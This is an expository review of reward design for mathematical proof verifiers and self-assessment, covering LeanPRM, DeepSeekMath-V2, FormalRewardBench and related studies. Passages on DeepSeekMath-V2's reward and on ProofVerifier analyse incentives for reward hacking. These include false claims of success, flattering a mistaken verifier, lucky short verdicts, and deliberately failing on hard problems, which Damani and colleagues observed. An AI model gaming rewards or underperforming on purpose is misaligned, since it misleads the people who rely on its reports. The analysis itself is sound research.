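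In one example, a model had to maximise the fraction (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*)/(*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. It assumed all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, although the true maximum is about 0.81. The solution was fluent and scored 0.736. The mean for the wrong solutions in its group was 0.643, so centring reduced its bonus to 0.093.

Suppose this solution was in a group of four, one of which had the right answer, and the bonus has a weight of 1. The table uses plausible scores for the other solutions.

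| Solution | Step score | Advantage from the answer | Total without centring | Total with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.600 | +1.73 | +2.33 | +2.33 |
| Wrong, fluent | 0.736 | −0.58 | +0.16 | −0.48 |
| Wrong | 0.700 | −0.58 | +0.12 | −0.52 |
| Wrong | 0.493 | −0.58 | −0.08 | −0.73 |

Without centring, training would make two of the wrong solutions more likely, even though the right one still ranks first. With centring, all three wrong solutions become less likely, though the fluent one's probability drops by slightly less than the others'. If every answer in the group were wrong, the fluent solution would keep its bonus of +0.093 and become more likely. In that case PROGRS, like VeriGate, relies on the scorer to rank wrong solutions correctly.

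Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems, with eight responses per problem. On MATH-500, answer-only training reached 68.4%, PROGRS without centring 67.8% and the full PROGRS method 74.9%. The standard deviations over ten runs were below one point, so centring clearly helped on this test. The uncentred version also did slightly worse than answer-only training on OlympiadBench but better on three other tests, so uncentred scores are not always harmful. The full method beat answer-only training on five of six tests.

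With a 7B model, the results were more mixed. PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for one of the answer-only models, but that model led by 66.0% to 57.0% on problems from the AMC, another American competition. These scores again count only right answers, so they show that centring can stop a step scorer from lowering accuracy, but not whether it makes the reasoning sounder.

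## Using Lean to label steps in ordinary-language proofs

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to label the steps of ordinary-language proofs, which avoids the cost of human labels. They needed Lean only to build the training data, and the verifiers they trained read ordinary mathematical prose. They did not train a model to write proofs, so their results show how well a model can judge proofs but not whether a proof writer would improve.

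### Writing every step twice

They started from about 17,800 existing Lean theorem statements, mostly on algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each one, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean tactic meant to carry it out. Lean then checked the tactics. They labeled the sentence at Lean's first error and all later sentences as incorrect, and the earlier ones as correct. Kim and Yun used a similar first-error rule to label tactics.

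The model wrote each proof in a single attempt without seeing Lean's output. With that output, it would have repaired its mistakes or given up, and the verifier needs those mistakes to learn from. All the mistakes came from real attempts to prove the theorem, because mistakes inserted on purpose might look quite different from the ones models make naturally.

A tactic can fail even when the sentence beside it is right. One attempt to show that 2^*d* − 1 divides 2^*n* − 1 whenever *d* divides *n* correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*^*m* − *y*^*m*, but its tactic cited that fact in a form the Lean library did not accept. A second model call therefore used Lean's error message to judge whether the mathematics or only the code was wrong. It could try once to repair the syntax without changing the mathematics. It sorted the remaining failures into ten classes, six for mathematical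 errors and four for problems with the Lean version of the proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded every proof whose first failure fell into one of those four classes and kept 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps in total.

They also had to stop the verifier from recognising incorrect proofs by superficial signs. One collection of theorems supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs and another supplied 75% of the correct ones, so during training they repeated the rarer kind of proof within each collection until correct and incorrect proofs were balanced. They also removed proofs in which the wording of the failing step gave away the error, but they missed at least one. Its failing step used 1 where the proof needed a number larger than an arbitrary bound, and the text described this as "the weak point of this attempted construction", so a verifier could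 flag the step from its wording alone.

### The verifier's reward

The verifier reads a theorem and its numbered steps, reasons about them, labels each step correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. For a proof that contains an error, let *C* be the share of the correct steps that it labels correct and *I* the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward is

0.7 × *C* × *I* + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

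If the proof has no error, the product *C* × *I* is replaced by a score of 1 if the verifier labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise. The overall score is 0 if the verdict contradicts the step labels.

In the paper's example, a proof has six steps and the last two are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has *C* = 1 and *I* = 1/2, so it earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65.

| Steps flagged | *C* | *I* | Verdict | Reward |
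|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | Right | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | Right | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | Right | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | Right | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0 |

Because the two shares are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step of this proof the same label gets no credit for its step labels.

The reward has no option for abstaining, so a verifier must choose a verdict even when it is unsure. Suppose it gets 1 for accepting a sound proof, 0 for accepting a flawed proof or rejecting a sound one, and an average of 0.65 for rejecting a flawed one, because it can locate the flaw only roughly. Rejection then has the higher expected reward only if the probability of a flaw is above 1/1.65, or about 61%. If the verifier could always locate the flaw exactly, the threshold would be 50%. The reward therefore favours acceptance over a wider range of probabilities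 when a verifier assigns some probability to a flaw but can't pinpoint it.

### Results with equal training

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on their labels for 500 updates. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the human step labels of PRM800K for the same number of updates, and a third to solve mathematics problems with a reward based only on the answer. The table gives the three models' scores on five tests.

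| Training of Qwen3-4B | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| PRM800K labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench is a held-out set of 200 proofs, and its score is the percentage on which the verifier gets every step label right. These proofs come from the same pipeline and Claude models as the training data, so the four external tests are better evidence. The Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench scores average the accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, so a verifier that accepts everything gets 50. ProcessBench and PRMBench mainly test whether a verifier finds the first error.

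The verifier trained on Lean's labels beat the one trained on human labels on three of the external tests but trailed by 8.1 points on ProcessBench, where it barely improved on the untrained model. The tests use different standards of proof. For Hard2Verify, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label solutions to olympiad problems, and a step passed only if it was correct and sufficiently supported. For ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told annotators to count a missing justification as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution. A verifier trained to flag any unjustified step should do well on Hard2Verify and report errors too early on ProcessBench.

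Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this explains most of the gap on ProcessBench. The number of solutions in which their verifier flagged a step before the one annotators had marked rose from 158 to 236 to 379 at three successive points in a longer training run. But they have not checked whether those early flags fell on true but unjustified steps. ProcessBench also has short solutions, like those in PRM800K, which gives the human-labelled data another advantage.

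The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret, because an answer in the wrong format counts as an error. Pandit and colleagues measured 77.6 on Hard2Verify for an untrained Qwen3-8B with their own prompt. In the LeanPRM experiments, the same model scored 52.4 before training and 66.7 after. Some of the improvement may come from learning to produce labels in the required format. The comparison with the verifier trained on PRM800K is fairer, since both verifiers were trained on the same format.

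A verifier can also pick the best of several proofs. IMO-GradingBench, which *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced, has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues drew 16 proofs per problem and let the verifier choose one that it accepted. The LeanPRM verifier chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for a random choice. The LeanPRM verifier's lead over a random choice amounts to about one more problem in 30. The PRM800K verifier did little better than chance because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

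Graders with more information can do much better. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes one that reads a reference solution and a marking scheme. On a different set of proofs, the ones it picked from 16 candidates averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a simple accept-or-reject grader and 4.62 for human graders. However, a new theorem has no reference solution available.

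### Solving problems does not teach judging

Training on problem solving raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it left the LeanPRM-Bench score unchanged and lowered the other four scores. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for models that write Lean proofs. They were interested in models that could give partial credit to failed Lean proofs.

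Their benchmark has 250 pairs, each with a correct Lean proof and an incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.5 helped produce the incorrect proofs by changing a single detail, adding comments that defend a faulty argument, writing Python instead of Lean, imitating common prover mistakes, or writing a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails. In one test, a model scores each proof separately and must give the correct one the higher score. In the other, it compares the two proofs directly and must choose the correct one in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

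| Model | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Selene-1-70B, trained as a judge | 46.8% | 44.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |

The specialised provers did worst. DeepSeek-Prover chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose whichever came first. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers learn to produce correct proofs and get little practice finding errors. Models trained as judges recognised the Python code almost every time, but none of the five in the detailed breakdown judged more than 22% of the long faulty proofs correctly.

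A prover can get one of the lowest scores without favoring incorrect proofs, because a model fails a pair if it rates both proofs equally, and fails every direct comparison if it always picks the first proof. The benchmark also tests only whether a model can distinguish a correct proof from an incorrect one, which Lean can already do. Partial credit requires ranking two failed proofs by how much each achieved, which the benchmark doesn't test.

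### Sound steps labelled as errors

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their labels by having Claude Opus 5 judge 99 proofs without seeing the labels. The proofs came from the pool as it was before they removed the Lean-related failures. The model disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

A second audit covered individual flagged steps, 30 from each of six error classes. In the four Lean-related classes, the auditor judged between 23 and 28 of the 30 steps sound, so the final data leave those classes out. In each of the two largest mathematical classes, "unjustified assumption" and "invalid inequality bound", it still judged 13 of the 30 steps sound. The prompt included the fact that a proof checker had flagged the step, which should have made the auditor more likely to find fault. With a sample of 30, the true share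 of sound steps in each of these two classes could be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths.

These mistakes matter because "unjustified assumption" is the largest class in the final data. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, in most of them the step was sound but its tactics failed for formal reasons, and the second model call misclassified it. If 43% of the flagged steps in LeanPRM-Bench were also sound, a perfect verifier would disagree with the labels on about 43 of the 100 incorrect proofs and score about 78%. A verifier that scored higher would then have partly learned the mistakes in the labels. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, scored between 71.7 and 80.3.

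The auditor is also a model and may be too lenient, but human experts found a similar problem in a related system. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and reports errors step by step. Of 1,020 correct steps that it translated faithfully, it marked 40 (4%) as wrong. Only 95 faithfully translated steps were wrong, so about three in ten of the steps it marked were correct. Some of these correct steps needed a fact that the tool's library lacked. In others, the student had not stated the dimensions of a matrix, which people often leave out.

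One proof in LeanPRM-Bench shows how debatable a label can be. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Each of the nine primes below 25 appears an even or odd number of times in a number's factorization, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. Step 5 removes such pairs until at most 512 numbers remain, and concludes that a set of *n* numbers yields at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs.

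The label for step 5 is "unjustified assumption", and the verdict of a LeanPRM verifier from the longer training run matched it. But the count is right, and the step outlines the induction that proves it, so many human graders would probably accept the step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first flagged a problem at step 6, which has a real gap. It counts a different square root for each pair's product, although 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 share the root 4. The proof should be rejected, but the label seems to place the first error one step too early.

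### A strict judge of unjustified claims

A verifier trained on these labels should flag unsupported assertions, which lenient verifiers often miss, but it would also flag some valid steps. If it reproduced the labels perfectly and the audit is right, about four in ten of its flags for unjustified assumptions would be wrong, including some on steps that a mathematician finds obvious but that take several tactics in Lean.

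The labels for correct steps are more trustworthy, because Lean accepted a matching tactic for each one and the auditor rarely disagreed. Even so, a trained verifier can accept a false step, because it predicts labels from prose without running Lean.

Using such a verifier to reward a model's proofs would probably encourage the model to justify more of its claims and break its arguments into smaller steps. This could make proofs easier to check, but also longer, and it could discourage valid arguments that are awkward to express in Lean. The model might also find wording that the verifier scores highly, as models trained on other step scorers have done. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mention this use only as future work, so none of these effects has been measured for their verifiers.

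### Labels from agreement between models

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built training data without Lean by labelling whole proofs. They varied the source of the problems, the model that wrote the proofs and its instructions. Depending on the instructions, the model wrote a new proof, rephrased a reference proof or filled in missing steps. Three models then gave five judgements of each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five judgements agreed.

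They checked samples of the agreed labels by hand, treating each combination of source, writer and instructions as a batch. Each batch had to pass three rounds of checks, and the last required 90% agreement with human judgement. They accepted 18 of the 30 batches they audited, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The final set had 20,904 proofs, including human-written solutions and some deliberately empty answers. The checks took less than 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling everything by hand.

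Requiring all three models to agree makes the labels more reliable but removes the proofs on which they disagree, which probably include many of the subtle ones. If all three miss the same error, the proof enters the data as correct unless a human checks it.

Training rewarded only the final verdict, so even random verdicts earned the reward about half the time. This reinforced short responses that accepted a proof after barely examining it, and garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. Yang and colleagues responded by changing the weights of long and short responses and having another model cancel the reward for garbled text. LeanPRM's step labels reduce the reward for lucky verdicts, because a verifier that rejects a flawed proof for the wrong reason loses up to 0.7 of the reward.

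Training raised accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for an 8-billion-parameter verifier and from 72.5% to 82.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The share of proofs with unjustified assumptions that the smaller verifier rejected rose from 53.3% to 61.7%. Its results for all types of error imply that, after training, it accepted about 43% of invalid proofs and about 90% of valid ones.

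Nobody has compared Lean labels with labels from a model judge on the same proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a verifier on their own proofs with a model judge's labels. Their verifier may therefore outperform one trained on PRM800K partly because it was trained on proofs instead of short solutions, and not only because the proofs were labeled with Lean.

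## Rewarding a model for grading its own proof accurately

The LeanPRM verifiers have not yet been used to train a model to write proofs. DeepSeek-AI did use a verifier to train DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025. The reward in that training also depends on how accurately the model grades its own proof. The system works in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean.

### Three grades for a proof

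The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It describes any faults and then gives one of three grades:

- **1** for a complete proof that justifies every step
- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

A proof that cites a published result without proving it cannot get a 1.

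To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample. If the expert's grade is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earns

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

An exact match earns 1, a miss by one level earns 0.5, and mistaking a worthless proof for a perfect one earns 0.

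### Checking the verifier's criticisms

This reward ignores the faults that the verifier lists, so a verifier could invent a fault in a flawed proof, grade it correctly and still earn the full reward. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) shows that verdicts are often right for the wrong reasons. It compares experts' analyses of 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems with those of eleven models. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to agree with the expert's, the figure fell to 55.1%.

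Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier to judge the first verifier's analysis. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. An analysis scores 0 if all the faults it reports are spurious, and 0.5 if only some are or if the faults are real but don't justify the grade. The researchers then multiply the first verifier's reward by this score.

On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The explanations seem to have become more trustworthy, but the real improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest, because they came from the meta-verifier, and training had just rewarded the verifier for scoring well with it.

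In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues found that rewarding explanations can improve verdicts too. A verifier rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its explanation rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain is at most four or five proofs.

Their check was also stricter, because it compared each explanation with an expert's full analysis and could penalise a missed fault. The DeepSeek meta-verifier is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A missed fault therefore lowers the DeepSeek verifier's reward only if it leads to the wrong grade.

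The two verifiers later labelled new proofs. The first wrote several analyses of each proof, and the second checked every analysis that reported faults. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade passed this check, the proof got that grade. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got a grade of 1. The remaining proofs were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

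Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no figures. If every analysis misses the same fault, the procedure gives the flawed proof a grade of 1 and adds it to the training data, and the next verifier learns to miss that fault too.

### The reward for a proof and its grade

When Shao and colleagues first asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The writer gives a proof, an analysis of that proof and a grade *s*′. The verifier grades the proof *s*, and the quality of the writer's analysis gets a score *m* between 0 and 1. The reward is

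0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

A response in the wrong format earns 0. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case, with *m* = 1.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Writer's own grade: 1 | Writer's own grade: 0.5 | Writer's own grade: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A correct proof receives a reward of 1 if the model grades it as correct and 0.76 if the model grades it 0. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the model grades it 0, and nothing if the model grades it as correct.

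Accurate grading cannot make up for a worse proof. A correct proof earns at least 0.76, a partly correct one between 0.38 and 0.62, and a worthless one at most 0.24. This ordering holds as long as the self-assessment carries less than a third of the total weight.

Shao and colleagues trained the writer with GRPO, which in its standard form divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This can make the smaller term matter far more than its weight suggests. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are worthless and the model admits this in only one of them. The rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the admission and −0.58 for each false claim. Under an answer-only reward, one correct answer among three failures gets the same advantages. On problems the model never solves, GRPO therefore reinforces admitting failure as strongly as it would reinforce success.

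The effect is different if one of the four attempts succeeds. If the writer grades that proof as correct, admits one failure and makes two false claims of success, the advantages are +1.68 for the correct proof, −0.17 for the admission and −0.76 for each false claim. The update then makes the admission slightly less likely, though it discourages the false claims much more. GRPO also gives the whole response the same advantage, so reinforcing an honest admission of failure also reinforces the failed proof before it.

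### Why the grade is not a confidence

Suppose a finished proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting a 0. If the writer grades it *s*′, the expected value of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| is

0.6*s*′ + 0.4(1 − *s*′) = 0.4 + 0.2*s*′

This rises steadily with *s*′, so the best grade is 1. The next table compares it with a score based on the squared distance, a proper scoring rule like the Brier score in RLCR.

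| Writer's own grade | Expected score, absolute distance | Expected score, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 (not an allowed grade) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The model would earn the most reward on average under squared distance by stating 0.6, the true probability. Under absolute distance, it would do best to state 1, whether the probability were 51% or 99%. If it wrote 100 proofs that each had a 60% chance of being right, absolute distance would favor grading them all 1, and about 40 of those grades would be wrong.

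In general, a reward based on absolute distance is highest on average when the self-assigned grade is the median of the grade distribution. If a proof has a 45% chance of a 1, a 15% chance of a 0.5 and a 40% chance of a 0, the median is 0.5, so the best self-assigned grade is 0.5. The reward therefore trains the writer to give a verdict rather than a calibrated confidence. If a proof can only get a 0 or a 1, the best self-assigned grade switches from 0 to 1 when the chance of a 1 passes 50%, the same threshold as with an error penalty of λ = 1.

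Using the squared distance instead of the absolute distance would not fully solve the problem while only three grades are allowed. The model would give a 0.5 to any proof with a 25% to 75% chance of success, so that grade could mean either "minor errors" or "I can't tell".

The check on the writer's analysis further favours claiming success, because an analysis that reports no faults always passes, whereas a grade of 0 must be supported by a real fault. Suppose the writer can identify a real fault in 70% of its worthless proofs. If *p* is the probability that the proof is right, claiming success has an expected self-assessment score of *p*, and admitting failure has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *p*). Admitting failure is better only when *p* is below about 41%. A writer with a 45% chance of being right therefore does better by claiming a perfect proof, even though the proof is more likely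 to be wrong.

The self-assigned grade also has to match the verifier's grade, which may be wrong. If the writer finds a flaw that the verifier will miss, reporting it and giving the proof a grade of 0 lowers the reward from 1 to 0.76. The training therefore encourages the writer to predict the verifier's grade, even when it is wrong.

### Admitting a fault and declining to answer

DeepSeekMath-V2 has no equivalent of "I don't know". The required format includes a proof, so a plain refusal earns 0, the same as a worthless proof that the writer claims is correct. The writer can earn the 0.24 for honesty only by submitting a flawed proof and explaining what is wrong with it. The prompt allows the writer to present unresolved issues in its final response, and describes a wrong solution claimed to be right as the worst response.

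This may be more useful to a reader than a refusal, because the flawed proof can contain ideas worth keeping and the analysis shows where it breaks down. But it creates a possible incentive to fail on purpose. A proof with an obvious, deliberate flaw earns a reliable 0.24 if the writer points the flaw out. An honest attempt earns more than that on average if the writer can always find its own mistakes. If it finds them only 70% of the time, an honest attempt with a low chance of success earns

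0.76*p* + 0.24 × 0.7(1 − *p*)

This is less than 0.24 when *p* is below about 12%. Damani and colleagues saw models give deliberately wrong answers when the Brier score was the only reward. Here the incentive to do this exists only on the hardest problems, and Shao and colleagues report no such behaviour.

### Results from the system's own verifier

The main test of self-assessment used 31 problems from the 2024 IMO Shortlist, the candidate problems for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model made 32 independent attempts at each problem. In each attempt, it wrote a proof, then graded and revised it until it gave the proof a 1 or had produced eight versions. Shao and colleagues then compared the average final proof with the one the model had graded highest among the 32.

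The self-selected proofs scored significantly higher than the average. The average also rose as the model had more chances to revise. Both results suggest that the model's grades are informative about the quality of its proofs. But the scores came from a majority vote of 32 analyses by DeepSeek's own verifier, whose scores the model had learned to predict. An error that both the model and the verifier miss would raise the score of a self-selected proof when it should lower it.

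The comparison also measures only how well the model ranks its proofs. It does not show how often proofs the model grades 1 are wrong, which a reader with a single proof needs to know. A model that gave too many of its proofs a perfect grade could still select better proofs than random choice.

DeepSeek also used its verifier to grade proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national high-school competition. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than the other two models in all five subject areas. This test favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because only that model had trained on rewards from this family of verifiers.

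### Results from mathematicians

For the hardest competitions, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search and had mathematicians grade the results. The same model first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses checking each proof. It then revised the best proofs in response to the analyses, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
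|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems at two levels of difficulty. According to a chart in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, the model scored 99.0% on the basic problems and 61.9% on the advanced ones.

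These grades are much stronger evidence of the system's ability to write proofs than scores from its own verifier, but they reveal less about self-assessment. Shao and colleagues note that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the model "typically identifies the genuine issues in its proofs". The second observation covers only four of the 24 competition problems. The search also used up to 64 separate analyses of a proof, and agreement among them is a different kind of evidence from the single grade that the writer attaches to its own work.

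No experiment isolates the effect of the 0.24 term. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a reward for the proof alone, so the effect of rewarding self-assessment can't be separated from the effects of a good verifier, repeated revision and a great deal of computation. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a similar reward that omits the term, but they don't explain why they dropped it or compare results with and without it.

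### Training a model only to judge

Other experiments test more broadly whether learning to judge solutions improves both a model's judgement and its ability to solve problems. Comparing existing models can't answer this, but it can show how closely the two skills are related. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models as provers and as judges on 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). Overall performance as a judge was only weakly related to proving ability (0.21).

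Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained the same models in two ways, for 1,000 updates each. One version learned to solve mathematics problems, with a reward based only on the final answer. The other learned only to judge its own solutions. It wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference. The model was then rewarded for correctly judging whether a given solution was right. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions in each batch and left out problems that the model failed on every attempt.

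They tested judgement on solutions by another model, and solving on six sets of competition and university-level problems.

| Qwen2.5 model | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

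Training models to judge improved their judging accuracy at every size, by 17 points for the smallest model and by 5 or 6 for the others. Training them to solve problems had no consistent effect on this accuracy. But the two kinds of training gave the 7B model almost the same accuracy, so the advantage of training to judge may shrink in larger models.

More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. The 7B model trained to judge also used about a quarter as many tokens per solution. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to notice its mistakes early. To test this, they gave models the beginnings of solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors. The model trained to judge recovered more often than the other versions.

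However, the models trained to solve may have been easy to match. In a separate test, the 1.5B models answered four sets of problems by majority vote. Training to solve raised the average score by only 0.3 points over the untrained model, while training to judge raised it by 2.1. The 7B results also vary between tests. The model trained to judge beat the one trained to solve by 3.8 points on MATH-500 but trailed it by 6.4 on AIME 2025.

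Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. Compared with training only to solve, alternating between the two raised average solving accuracy by 2.5 points for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B model and 1.4 for the 7B model. Mixing both objectives into every update worked less well, changing accuracy by +0.9, 0.0 and −1.7 points respectively. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

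In each round, DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a verifier, uses it as the starting point for the writer, and then trains the writer with a reward that covers both the proof and the self-assessment. If Chen and colleagues' results on small models carry over, alternating between the two kinds of training may help the writer more than the self-assessment term in its reward, which has a weight of 0.24. But that study trained models to judge final answers, not proofs, and did not test a reward that scores a solution and its grade in the same response.

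### Ratings in place of verdicts

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a judge that can express degrees of confidence. Their Explanatory Verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, reads two solutions to the same problem, explains its view of them and rates each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). They first convert a rating *v* into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9:

0.1 + 0.08*v*

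The reward is the logarithmic score of this probability, summed over the two solutions. The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 keep the penalty for a confident error from becoming very large. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the logarithmic score led models to give deliberately wrong answers. That cannot happen here because the judge rates solutions that already exist.

Under the Explanatory Verifier's reward, the best rating for a solution with a 60% chance of being right is 6.25, since 0.1 + 0.08 × 6.25 = 0.6. DeepSeekMath-V2 would favour a grade of 1 for the same solution. The Explanatory Verifier's best rating is 10 for any solution with at least a 90% chance of being right, and 0 for any with at most a 10% chance. A judge that always gave the best rating would therefore look somewhat overconfident to a reader who took a 10 to mean 100%.

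Before training, the model gave most solutions a 10, and at every rating only about half of the solutions were correct. After training, the ratings spread across the scale, and the share of correct solutions rose with the rating, close to perfect calibration. Garg and colleagues show this in a chart but do not report a calibration error.

At one stage of training, the ratings clustered around 5. This is the best rating for a model that can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it doesn't help the user. Garg and colleagues took this as a sign that the problems were too hard for the available reasoning length, so they raised the limit and removed the hardest problems.

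Learning to judge did not make the model worse at solving problems. Its accuracy went from 77% to 78% on AIME 2024 and from 66% to 68% on AIME 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so these changes are smaller than one problem, and Garg and colleagues describe the two models as statistically similar. They trained on a narrow set of data, with 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 mathematics questions, plus some programming problems. They excluded proof questions because a program had to be able to check every label, so their results do not show whether a model can learn calibrated ratings for proofs.

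## Verifier-approved proofs judged by outside mathematicians

DeepSeek tested its model's self-assessment mainly with its own verifier, so those tests cannot reveal errors that both the model and the verifier miss. Graders who had no part in the training can catch such errors. In 2026, official graders marked the proofs an Nvidia system submitted to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and specialists examined proofs that OpenAI and Google DeepMind models wrote for current research problems.

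### A reward without self-assessment

Moshkov and colleagues built the Nvidia system from three versions of one large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first is the general release. They trained the second to imitate about 415,000 model-written examples, more than half of which were judgments of proofs. They trained the third to write proofs by reinforcement learning. They modelled the reward on that of DeepSeekMath-V2, but based it only on the verifier's grade for the proof and gave no weight to the model's assessment of its own proof.

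With this setting, admitting a flaw receives no reward, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts failed. Moshkov and colleagues made such groups rarer by choosing 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

The second version still had some practice in assessing its own work, because the proof-writing examples it was trained to imitate had to include a self-evaluation next to the solution. But these self-evaluations did not affect whether the system accepted a proof.

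### Sixteen votes for every proof

For each problem, the three versions of the model write 384 proofs in the first round. The two specially trained versions then each judge every proof eight times, without a reference solution, on DeepSeek's scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The system accepts a proof only if it scores 1 in all 16 judgments. The two judges also write some of the proofs, but they read the proof afresh for each judgment.

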